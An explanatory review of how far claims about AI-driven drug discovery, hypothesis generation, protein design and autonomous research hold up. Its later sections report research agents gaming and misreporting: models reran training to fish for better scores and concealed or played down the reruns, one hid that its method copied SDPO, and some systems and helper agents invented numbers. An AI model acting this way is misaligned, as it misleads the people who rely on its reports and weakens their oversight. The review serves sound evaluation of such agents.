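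Takeda gives AI more credit. Graham Heap, who leads its zasocitinib programme, told Dermatology Times that AI can "massively increase the throughput" of compounds that researchers design and screen. According to AIAIAI.FYI's tracker, Nimbus combined simulation with machine learning, so his description has some basis. But Nimbus calls itself "fundamentally a drug discovery company" that adopts other people's technologies, from physics-based design to machine learning (*Evolving Drug Discovery*, LifeSciVC blog, 2026).

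Three large trials confirm that zasocitinib works, although Takeda paid for them. The claim that AI discovered it remains contested. Based on the published account, it is fairer to say that the drug was designed with heavy use of computer simulation. Its success also provides little evidence about whether AI can choose good targets, because deucravacitinib had already shown that blocking TYK2 helps people with psoriasis.

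### Four candidates that stopped

Companies stopped the four candidates below, but not always because a trial had shown that the drug didn't work.

| Candidate | Condition | Last trial | Why the company stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Phase 1 | Results did not meet its criteria for continuing |
| EXS-21546 | Cancer | Phase 1/2 | It thought a dose that was both safe and effective was unlikely |
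| BEN-2293 | Eczema | Phase 2a | The drug did no better than a placebo against itch or inflammation |
| REC-994 | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Phase 2 and its extension | Early signs of benefit did not last |

In January 2020, the British company Exscientia and the Japanese company Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma announced that DSP-1181 would be the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. They said the research had taken less than a year instead of the usual four and a half. Chemists had worked on the target, a serotonin receptor, for decades, so the AI's contribution was to design a molecule for it quickly. The candidate failed phase 1, its first test in people, and Sumitomo ended the project, so nobody found out whether it would have helped patients with the disorder it was meant to treat. The failure doesn't contradict the claim about speed, since a molecule can be designed quickly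 and still fail in trials.

In October 2023, Exscientia stopped work on EXS-21546, a drug that blocks a receptor tumours use to suppress the immune system. The company had concluded that the gap between an effective dose and a harmful one would probably be too narrow, and it moved the money to other projects. The trial ended before it could measure any benefit, so the drug's efficacy is unknown and this should not count as a failed test.

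BEN-2293, an eczema ointment from BenevolentAI, clearly failed on efficacy. The company had used its software to identify a family of receptors that it thought caused both the itch and the inflammation of eczema, and it designed the ointment to block them. In April 2023 it reported the results of a placebo-controlled trial with 91 patients. The trial met its primary endpoint because the ointment was safe, but the ointment reduced neither itch nor inflammation more than the placebo did. The company announced about 180 job cuts the following month.

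REC-994 is the most useful case for judging early results like rentosertib's. Researchers found a possible new use for this known compound by screening about 2,100 existing drugs and other compounds on diseased cells and using software to pick out the ones that made the cells look healthy again. The Utah company Recursion grew out of this work. Recursion's phase 2 trial of REC-994 gave 62 patients either a placebo or one of two doses for a year, with safety as the primary endpoint.

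In September 2024 Recursion announced that the trial had met that endpoint. It also reported that brain scans suggested smaller lesions in patients on the higher dose, although neither the patients nor their doctors noticed any improvement. The company planned to continue, but the trend on the scans disappeared when it followed the patients for longer. Recursion dropped REC-994 in May 2025, in the same announcement as cuts to several other projects. The longer follow-up had removed the evidence that the drug worked, so the decision was not purely financial.

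Like the REC-994 trial, rentosertib's phase 2a trial had about 20 patients in each group and safety as its primary endpoint, and its sign of benefit came from a secondary measure. That sign, a rise in lung capacity, is more direct evidence of health than a change on a scan. But it was observed over only 12 weeks, while the effect of REC-994 had appeared to last a year.

### Halicin and abaucin

Two antibiotics that universities announced as AI discoveries have not been tested in patients. In 2020 a team led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a model on 2,335 molecules, each labelled by whether it stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. The model then ranked about 6,000 other compounds, most of them existing drugs or drug candidates. The team tested 99 of the highest-ranked compounds, and 51 stopped *E. coli* from growing. From these it chose a failed diabetes drug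 candidate that was structurally unlike ordinary antibiotics, named it halicin, and found that it cured infections in mice.

Booq and colleagues in Saudi Arabia tested halicin independently in 2021 and confirmed that it stops several disease-causing bacteria from growing in the laboratory. Like the original team, they found that it does not stop *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common cause of hospital infections.

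In 2023, researchers at MIT and McMaster University in Canada followed with abaucin. They trained a model on about 7,500 molecules to look for drugs against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, another dangerous hospital bacterium, then tested 240 of its suggestions and found nine promising ones. Abaucin reduced wound infections in mice and had little effect on most other bacteria, an advantage because it would spare harmless ones.

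Neither drug has a publicly reported trial in people. The laboratory findings still hold, but news reports of "a new antibiotic" claimed more than those findings showed, since nobody knows yet what dose of either drug a person could safely take or whether it would cure an infection. In both cases the AI chose a compound from a list of existing molecules, so the discovery was a new use for that compound.

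### How often AI-derived candidates succeed

The most widely cited count is Jayatunga and colleagues' *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). They are mostly consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises drug companies, including on how to use AI, so their employer benefits if the field looks promising. They counted candidates from companies built around AI and used a broad definition that included new targets, new molecules, vaccines and new uses for old drugs. By the end of 2023, 75 such candidates had entered trials:

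| Phase | Completed | Succeeded | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 21 | 88% | 68% to 97% |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 12% to 74% |
| 3 | 0 | – | – | – |

The intervals calculated from the counts are too wide to support much of a conclusion about phase 2. Four successes out of ten are consistent with AI-derived drugs doing much worse or much better than ordinary ones.

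The comparison also depends on which ordinary drugs are used as the baseline. Dubach (2026), in *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds*, gives historical average success rates of 40% to 65% for phase 1 and about 40% for phase 2, which would make the AI candidates better in phase 1 and no different in phase 2. The FDA's figures are 70% for phase 1, which is within the interval for AI, and 33% for phase 2. An industry study of trials from 2011 to 2020 found 29% for phase 2. AI looks slightly better than these last two phase 2 figures, but ten drugs are too few for the difference to be meaningful. Insilico's researchers, who have good reason to be optimistic, wrote in their rentosertib paper that AI-discovered drugs had generally failed in phase 2 about as often as others.

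The number of successes also depends on how success is defined. BEN-2293 and REC-994 both met their primary endpoints, so both would count as successes by that measure. Whether AI has produced a phase 3 success now depends almost entirely on whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, which is disputed. If it doesn't, the question will stay open until there are results from rentosertib and similar drugs. According to the AIAIAI.FYI tracker, the FDA had not yet fully approved any AI-discovered or AI-designed drug by October 2026.

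Even if the high success rate in phase 1 is real, it is little evidence that the drugs help patients. Phase 1 trials mostly test whether healthy people can tolerate a drug, so a drug with no benefit can pass. AI may well be good at designing tolerable drugs, because chemists have decades of data on which molecules dissolve, reach the bloodstream or damage the liver, and a model can learn from them. There is far less data on whether blocking a given protein will relieve a disease in people, because each answer requires a trial like the one that ended development of BEN-2293. A company can also improve its phase 1 record by choosing targets that others have already shown to be safe.

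Passing phase 1 more often has some value, but how much depends on whether the extra candidates are as likely to work as the others. At the rates in the industry study, about 52 of 100 ordinary candidates pass phase 1 and 15 also pass phase 2. If 88 passed phase 1 and the same share of them passed phase 2, about 25 would reach phase 3. But if AI is mainly better at designing harmless molecules, many of the extra 36 will fail in phase 2 instead, after the company has spent more money and more patients have taken part.

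## Checking biological hypotheses and designs in the laboratory

Since 2025, companies have announced several AI systems that suggest what causes a disease and which molecule might help. Each hypothesis needs an experiment whose result could count against it, and a search for whether the system had already been given the idea.

### What counts as a test

Suppose an AI system proposes that a drug kills leukemia cells by blocking a protein called P. A researcher adds the drug to leukemia cells in a dish, and they die. This is weak evidence, because bleach would kill them too. The researcher therefore gives healthy blood cells the same dose. If they also die, the drug may just be generally toxic. To test whether the drug works by blocking P, the researcher needs leukemia cells that lack P. If the drug kills those just as easily, it works in some other way.

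Each of these experiments could produce a result that counts against the hypothesis, which would be impossible if the hypothesis were as vague as "inflammation plays a role in leukemia". It helps to choose the measure of success in advance, as in a patient trial.

### Did the system already have the idea?

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data end. If a finding became public only after that date, the model can't have learned it in training. But many research systems also search the web while they work, so anyone checking a claim needs to know what the system looked up. The scientists may also have described the finding before the cutoff, in a conference talk, a thesis or a patent application.

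Testing an AI against unpublished results gives better protection against the possibility that it has already seen the answer. Scientists who have finished an experiment but not published it ask the AI for a hypothesis and compare its answer with what they found. First Proof used the same idea in mathematics when it encrypted its solutions. In biology, this method also saves years of laboratory work because the experiment is already done.

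Matching a sealed result shows that the system didn't copy the finding from a publication. It doesn't rule out that earlier papers contained most of the reasoning, or that the wording of the question revealed the answer. Unless the number of attempts is reported, one match is also weak evidence of how often the system is right.

In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel (2026) argues that outsiders can't properly check whether an AI's idea is new. Companies don't let them search the training data, and even if they did, the idea might be there in different words or another language. Companies also update their models continuously, so even the original team may be unable to repeat the exchange that produced the idea. Mossel wants developers to publish the training code, a searchable copy of the data, the model itself and a full transcript of what people typed. Few companies are likely to release the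 code, data or model, but the transcript is easier to provide and would show how much of the idea came from the scientists.

### How genetic parasites move between bacteria

In February 2025, Google announced the AI co-scientist (later called Co-Scientist), a system for generating hypotheses. It consists of several copies of Google's Gemini model with different jobs. Some search the literature and propose hypotheses, one reviews them, and another compares them in pairs and ranks them as in a chess tournament. The system then revises the best ones and repeats the process.

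The system's own ranking isn't evidence that a hypothesis is true. Google also asked biomedical experts to rank Co-Scientist's answers to 11 research questions against those of three ordinary AI models. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) reports that Co-Scientist's average rank was 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. That was the best of the four, but random ranking would give an average of 2.5.

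The best-known test of Co-Scientist used an unpublished result. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London study stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which are found in bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. To spread, cf-PICIs use phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium, and the tail largely determines which species the phage can infect. A cf-PICI makes its own shell but no tail.

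The team had found the same cf-PICIs in different species of bacteria and spent years working out how they got there. Its experiments showed that cf-PICI shells can pick up tails from many phages, including ones that infect other species. According to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, validating a new hypothesis could take years, so the team asked Co-Scientist a question the team could already answer. Two days later, the system's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of various phages to widen their range of hosts.

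BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* reported that the hypothesis was unique to the team and that nobody had published it. This was true of the complete hypothesis, but the team had published an important part of it in 2023, in a paper showing that cf-PICIs take phage tails. Co-Scientist had that paper among its inputs. When they published it, the researchers thought that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up tails floating outside the cell.

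The remaining step was fairly short. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* gives the question as how cf-PICIs could spread across bacterial species. Someone who knows that cf-PICIs steal phage tails, and that tails determine which species a phage can infect, has good reason to suggest that they use tails from several kinds of phage. The researchers had known both facts too, but their assumption about the single cell had led them away from the answer. Co-Scientist may have succeeded partly because it gave that assumption little weight.

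Penadés agreed that "everything was already published, but in different bits," and said the system had managed to put them together. His team also assessed the other four of Co-Scientist's five highest-ranked hypotheses and says some of the five opened new lines of research in its laboratories.

The claim counts as narrowed. Co-Scientist proposed the right mechanism before the result was public, but it already had much more of the answer than the first reports suggested. Comparing its two days with the team's several years is unfair, because the team spent much of that time on experiments that were needed to show the top hypothesis was right, and Co-Scientist did none.

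### Co-Scientist's leukemia and liver drugs

Google also tested hypotheses that nobody knew to be true or false. Co-Scientist searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs for ones that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists looked at its 30 highest-ranked suggestions and chose five to test on cells. Three (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) slowed the growth of leukemia cells, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate had little or no effect.

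Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, worked against leukemia cells in a dish at very low concentrations. But doctors had already tried it in a phase 2 trial on leukemia patients whose earlier treatments had failed, and it had helped few of them. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. The cell experiment can't show whether the drug would work better in those patients.

The team then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukemia. Experts chose three, and only one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. Gottweis and colleagues measured how much of it was needed to halve the growth of four kinds of leukemia cell and one kind of blood cell without leukemia:

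| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (no leukemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukemia) | 1,750 |

The paper emphasizes that KG-1a cells were 18 times as sensitive as the cells without leukemia, which is promising. But HL-60 cells were only about a fifth as sensitive as those cells, and MOLM-13 cells about a tenth. A dose strong enough to slow those two leukemias would probably harm other blood cells first.

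It is also uncertain why KIRA6 works. Researchers designed it to block the protein IRE1α, but it also blocks others, including KIT, which helps some leukemias grow. Targeting IRE1α in this leukemia wasn't a new idea. Co-Scientist found earlier work on it and rated its own hypothesis as only moderately novel, which was fair.

The team also tested seven drug combinations on two kinds of leukemia cell for synergy, meaning that the drugs do more together than expected from their separate effects. Five combinations were synergistic in MOLM-13 cells and three in KG-1a cells, but only two in both.

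These experiments could have contradicted Co-Scientist's predictions, and several did. Gottweis and colleagues report the failures as well as the successes, which makes the successes more credible. Four of the eight single drugs slowed leukemia cells, but the main text doesn't compare them with drugs that the oncologists picked without the system, so readers can't tell how many an expert would have found alone. The main text also reports no replication of the leukemia results by another laboratory, and it describes the validation as preliminary.

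In the liver study, Co-Scientist proposed targets for treating fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue. The targets were proteins that switch genes on and off by changing how DNA is packaged. Researchers at Stanford University took drugs that act on three of these proteins and tested them on organoids, tiny clumps of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Drugs against two of the three reduced fibrosis without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs was vorinostat, an approved cancer drug.

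Steven O'Reilly, of the British biotechnology company Alcyomics, objected that the drugs were already well known to reduce fibrosis. Evidence for drugs like vorinostat dates back to at least 1999, when researchers reported that trichostatin A, which blocks the same family of enzymes, kept rat liver cells from turning into the kind that makes scar tissue. The Stanford experiment is still useful evidence about human tissue, but it tested a new drug from a known class rather than an entirely new idea.

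### Robin and ripasudil

A similar question about novelty applies to Robin, an AI system that FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, announced in May 2025. FutureHouse reported that Robin had found a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. In this disease, cells at the back of the eye stop clearing away debris properly.

Robin combines AI agents that read papers with one that analyzes data. It proposed treating the disease by making these cells take in more debris, and suggested drugs that might do so. FutureHouse's scientists tested the drugs on human cells in the laboratory and gave Robin the results. One of the chemicals that worked blocks an enzyme called ROCK. In the next round Robin suggested ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan already use as eye drops for glaucoma, and it worked better. Robin then proposed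 an experiment to see which genes the treatment had switched on, and the results pointed to a gene involved in removing fats from cells.

FutureHouse said that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration before. Critics replied that scientists had already suggested other ROCK inhibitors for macular degeneration. In 2015, for example, a Harvard team reported that blocking one form of ROCK reduced abnormal blood vessels in the eyes of mice. That study doesn't contain Robin's hypothesis, because such vessels are typical of the wet form of the disease and the proposed mechanism was different. But it would have given Robin, or a person reading the literature, a reason to consider ROCK inhibitors.

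Both statements can be true because one is about a single drug and the other is about its class. The experiment supports the prediction that ripasudil makes cells in a dish take in more debris, but it doesn't show that this would slow vision loss. FutureHouse's announcement didn't include a replication by an outside laboratory, so the announcement alone doesn't confirm the result.

### C2S-Scale and silmitasertib

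In October 2025, Google and Yale University announced a hypothesis from C2S-Scale, a model trained on the activity of genes in individual cells. The researchers represent each cell as a "sentence" that lists its genes in order of activity, and the model learns patterns in these lists much as a language model learns patterns in text.

The team wanted to make tumours more visible to the immune system. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, a process called antigen presentation, and immune cells use these fragments to recognize cancer. The team used the model to predict the effects of more than 4,000 drugs, both with and without a weak immune signal from a protein called interferon. It was looking for a drug that would increase antigen presentation when the signal was present but do little when it was absent. The model picked out silmitasertib, an experimental cancer drug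 that blocks an enzyme called CK2.

This prediction was unusually easy to test because it would have been wrong if silmitasertib had increased antigen presentation by itself or had added nothing to the effect of interferon. In human cells of a type that was not in the training data, silmitasertib alone had no effect, a low dose of interferon alone had a small effect, and the two together increased antigen presentation by about 50%.

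Leakage from the training data is harder to assess. Google acknowledged that scientists already knew CK2 influenced the immune system, but said nobody had reported that silmitasertib increased antigen presentation. It also said that 10% to 30% of the drugs the model highlighted had already been reported to have related effects. These rediscoveries suggest that the model picks sensible candidates, but they may also reflect the scientific text in its training data.

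Google described the result as a potential new pathway for cancer therapy. That goes well beyond the experiment, which did not involve tumours in living animals or immune cells killing cancer. The two institutions that made the claim also ran the test, and the announcement reported no outside replication.

### Kosmos

Edison Scientific, a FutureHouse spin-off, released Kosmos in November 2025. A user gives it a dataset and a goal, and it spends up to 12 hours analyzing the data, reading papers (about 1,500 in a typical run) and writing a report.

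Edison had independent scientists grade 102 statements from three of these reports. They judged 79.4% to be accurate, but the share varied greatly with the type of statement:

| Type of statement | Graded | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Claim about the literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines findings | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |

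The interpretations are the statements most likely to appear in a headline, and they were the least reliable. This may be partly because errors accumulate. If a conclusion depends on two data analyses and one claim about the literature, each as accurate as the table shows, all three will be right only about 60% of the time. Edison also warned that Kosmos often pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically unimportant. The 57.9% figure comes from only 19 statements, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths.

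Edison also presented seven discoveries. Three matched other scientists' findings that were unpublished or posted only as preprints, and Edison said that Kosmos hadn't opened those manuscripts during its runs. This is similar to the Imperial test, but a preprint is a weaker check than a sealed result because the underlying language models could have seen it in training. Edison described the other four discoveries as new. The accuracy grades don't show whether those four are new, and grading a report doesn't replicate its findings.

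### OpenAI's protein designs

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. A designed protein is easier to test than a hypothesis about a disease because a laboratory can make the protein and measure whether it binds to its intended target.

In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed very small proteins called minibinders for five human targets. OpenAI's partner, Onava, made and tested 322 of them and found evidence of binding for 35, or 10.9%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, gives the number for each target:

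| Target | Designs that bound |
|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 |
| VEGF-A | 8 |
| PD-L1 | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 |
| TrkA | 1 |

More than half of the successes were against a single target. Only one protein succeeded against TrkA, so if that result were a false positive, the number of targets with a success would fall from five to four.

Designing a protein usually involves choosing a three-dimensional shape, then finding a sequence of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) that will fold into it. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes. A specialized biology model, SolubleMPNN, chose the sequences, and two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, filtered the candidates before Onava made any. The 10.9% is therefore the success rate of the whole process. Measuring GPT-6.2's contribution would require putting shapes from another source through the same sequence model and filters, and testing them against the same targets.

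凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares the result with the 19% success rate in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized model that designs protein shapes. The gap suggests that GPT-6.2 hasn't surpassed such tools, but the two experiments differed in too many ways for a precise comparison. Some targets are much easier to bind than others, as OpenAI's results show.

A general-purpose model can also operate the specialized tools itself. Anthropic tested this in August 2026. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes giving Claude long instructions on how to run a design project, without telling it where on a target to bind. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) reports that 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound, with successes against 14 of the 15 targets that could be measured. Two outside companies made and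 tested the proteins. To reduce the risk of leakage, Anthropic included two targets from design competitions so recent that they were unlikely to be in the training data.

OpenAI's models did better when they started from a known structure. When OpenAI asked them for new versions of the loops that small antibodies use to bind their targets, 128 of 182 designs (70%) still bound. This task is easier because the original antibody already has a shape that works. Some computer benchmark scores could also be inflated, because the benchmarks used public structures and OpenAI acknowledges that the models may have memorized some of them.

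A drug has to do more than bind to its target. IL-17A, for example, promotes inflammation by attaching to a receptor on cells. A minibinder could stick to a part of IL-17A that doesn't touch the receptor, which would leave the inflammation unchanged. It might also let go too quickly to be useful, stick to other proteins in the body or provoke an immune reaction. According to Faisal, OpenAI published no measurements of how tightly the minibinders bind, how strongly they affect cells or how toxic they are. The company calls the work a proof of concept and says it next wants to test whether the minibinders do anything useful once attached.

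## Checking research done and written up by autonomous agents

People did the laboratory work for Robin and chose the datasets for Kosmos. In machine learning, where the experiments are computer programs, a research agent can do almost everything itself, from choosing an idea to writing the paper. The paper is then only the agent's account of its own work, so a checker also needs the code and records behind it.

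### What to inspect besides the paper

Suppose an agent's paper reports that a new training method raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 82%. The checker first looks for those two numbers in the experiments' output files, because language models sometimes report figures that no experiment produced. The checker then reads the code, which may not do what the paper describes. The agent may also have taken the 80% from an older experiment with different settings instead of running the old method again.

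The checker then counts the runs, including those the agent discarded. Training involves random choices, such as the order in which a model sees its examples, so the same program gives a slightly different score each time. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, the best of ten identical runs will be about two points above the average. An agent that ran the old method once and the new one ten times could therefore truthfully report 82% even if the new method is no better than the old one.

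Finally, the checker reads the log, which records the agent's instructions, the commands it ran and what it wrote while working. The log can show where an idea came from and whether the agent had noted that a result was unreliable.

### The first AI Scientist

Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist in 2024, a few months before its faulty test of CUDA kernels. The company said the system could "automate the entire research lifecycle", including reviewing its own papers, for about $15 a paper.

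Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) published the first thorough outside evaluation, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They ran the system with OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. It was less autonomous than they had expected, since they had to supply a dataset, two example ideas and a working program for it to modify.

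The evaluators gave the AI Scientist two example ideas that they knew weren't new. The system came up with ten more and labelled all 12 as novel, although they included several well-known techniques. To judge novelty, it searched a database of papers by keyword and called an idea new if it found no clear match.

Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The system wrote papers about the other seven, and four of these contained wrong or invented numbers. One paper was about e-fold cross-validation, a way to save computing time when testing a model. The system planned to compare four settings but left the program on the first one throughout. It also didn't rerun the standard method, so e-fold cross-validation appeared to perform better, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible by design. A mistake like the fixed setting is easy to see in the code but hard to detect from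 the paper alone. Another paper claimed an energy saving because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although the program used more memory.

Sakana had described the accuracy of the system's own reviewer as "near-human". The reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers, but it missed the most serious errors. It was also too strict with papers written by people, rejecting nine out of ten, including four that a conference had accepted. The only one it accepted was one the conference had rejected.

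Even so, the evaluators called the AI Scientist a significant leap forward. It produced complete manuscripts for about $6 each in model fees and 3.5 hours of human work, although they compared the manuscripts to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They tried only one topic and one dataset, so the system might have done better elsewhere. Sakana's claim counts as narrowed. The AI Scientist could get from an idea to a manuscript, but people had to prepare the experiment, and neither its results nor its judgments of novelty were reliable.

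### The workshop paper

A later version could write its own starting code. In 2025 Sakana's team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organizers' consent. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., *Nature*, March 2026) reports that reviewers knew some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short.

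The team then withdrew the successful paper, as it had promised to do regardless of the outcome, so the withdrawal doesn't indicate an error. The organizers said they would very probably have accepted the paper.

People selected the papers but didn't edit them. They kept the most promising outputs at each stage and chose the final three by checking that the topic was suitable, the code worked and the formatting was correct. Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering the same papers would still have existed, along with others and at a higher total cost. That is true, but those other papers mean that one acceptance in three isn't the system's success rate. The workshop's bar also wasn't very high. It accepted 70% of submissions, so it would have accepted about two of three average papers. The main conference accepted 32%, and the team's own researchers judged that none of the three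 papers was good enough for it.

An AI-generated paper is confirmed to have passed peer review at a workshop, but passing is fairly weak evidence that its findings are right. Reviewers at AI conferences aren't expected to check every line. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also note that when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances, which hides how many it submitted.

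Another company, Intology, has reported a more impressive acceptance, that of a paper by its system Zochi for the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. But people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

Lu and colleagues also found that the AI Scientist writes better papers when it runs on newer models, but the scores came from the team's own reviewing software. That software would have accepted 52% of the papers from 2025 that the conference had rejected. The equivalent figure for human reviewers, from the NeurIPS experiment, is 17%.

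### Epoch's attempt to have agents rediscover a training method

Epoch AI compared agents with a known human result to avoid relying on reviewers' opinions (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a better way to improve a language model after its initial training. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

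On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it slowed training, and some of the gain came from steps the task didn't allow. After Epoch corrected for both, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Their logs show that they recognized this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Owen and Bye aren't sure whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. Either way, they had to check every result instead of trusting the write-ups.

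While Epoch was finishing the study, two newer models came out that had probably learned about SDPO in training. Epoch tested them too, although for them it was no longer a test of invention:

| Model | Had it probably seen SDPO? | Result | Problem with the write-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 15% of SDPO's gain | Didn't mention the reruns and barely acknowledged the earlier methods it used |
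| Claude Fable 5 | No | No improvement | Mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some measures |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | The highest score, but below SDPO's | Didn't say that its method came from a partial copy of SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | Tried SDPO, gave up on it and scored below it | Presented as its main new idea a change that had contributed little |

Astra's log showed that the model had searched the starting code for the word "SDPO", a clear case of leakage that a reader of the write-up alone would have missed. The two newer models' results also suggest that agents have trouble both finding good ideas and carrying them out.

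The test compares the agents with only one successful human project, so it doesn't show how often a typical researcher with the same computing time would have matched SDPO. Owen and Bye describe their results as preliminary and say that recent models do far better than those of a year ago.

Repeating an experiment is good practice if the agent reports all the scores. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. The testers ran each solution 200 times, which makes the random error in the average about 14 times smaller than in a single run. Fable still came out ahead, and it introduced new ideas, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made small adjustments, such as shortening the training.

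### Two research questions without a score to raise

Agents in a speed contest can measure their progress after every change, but much research has no such score. Kirgis and colleagues designed their study to test agents on this kind of research. They gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written the papers to review what it wrote. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model for tabular data was built for.

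The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold (software that gives a model its tools and instructions). For each question, it had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for graphics processors. As in First Proof, using unpublished work guarded against leakage.

The reviewers scored the first paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the second 1 ("strong reject"). The agent had begun with hypotheses much like the reviewers' own, but it abandoned the most ambitious ones within about ten hours, after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. In the second project, it tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

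The agent could ask another copy of the model to review its drafts, and in about fifteen rounds that reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims instead of starting again. It finished both projects with more than half of its model budget unspent.

The same study contains some of the best evidence in favor of agents. Opus 4.8 ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem without help, including repeated crashes on four rented machines. Most of the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected it to get stuck. The agent also supplied a single script that reproduces all of its results. The team read the raw model output and all of the code, and found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to reach a more attractive conclusion. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but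 the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case before the final draft.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's own summary, says its members spent over a hundred hours analyzing the logs for this inspection. Few people will spend that long checking a paper that cost an agent's owner a few dollars.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, to see whether the model or the scaffold had caused the failures. This time the agent found real data, but most of the other failures recurred. It used up its budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the one it chose.

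In this project, GPT-5.6 Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance and honestly reported a negative result, but it concealed its reruns in Epoch's test. One possible reason is that Epoch asked for a higher score, which the model could get by chance, whereas here it had to satisfy a reviewer. An agent's honest reporting on one task is therefore weak evidence that it will report honestly on another.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approaches. Several of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they disclose this. They have released the reviews and many of the records so that others can check their interpretation.

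### How agents handled evidence in 619 tasks

Agents in these two projects gave up on ideas too soon, but a larger study in chemistry and materials science found that agents often hold on to ideas too long. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that researchers examined each step of 619 scientific reasoning tasks. The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks, made unsupported claims in 53%, and changed their conclusions in response to contrary evidence in 26%.

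*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, each in two scaffolds. Across more than 25,000 runs, the agents did tasks such as simulating molecules, operating a real atomic force microscope and identifying unknown metals in a simulated solution. In the metals task, the agent chooses which chemicals to add and watches for a color change or a solid forming. Its sample is limited, so each test should rule something out.

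The agents did well when they only had to follow a known procedure. The best came close to perfect scores on guided simulations, but none reached 60% on the hardest versions of the metal problem. They were also inconsistent, with an under 5% chance of succeeding four to six times in a row on problems of this kind.

The percentages for reasoning came from a sample of the runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step, for example as a hypothesis, a test or a change of belief, and software then searched for patterns such as a hypothesis that no test followed. Sonnet was also one of the models under study, so it was labelling some of its own work. This is less worrying because human experts checked 25 of the records and agreed with its labels about 96% of the time.

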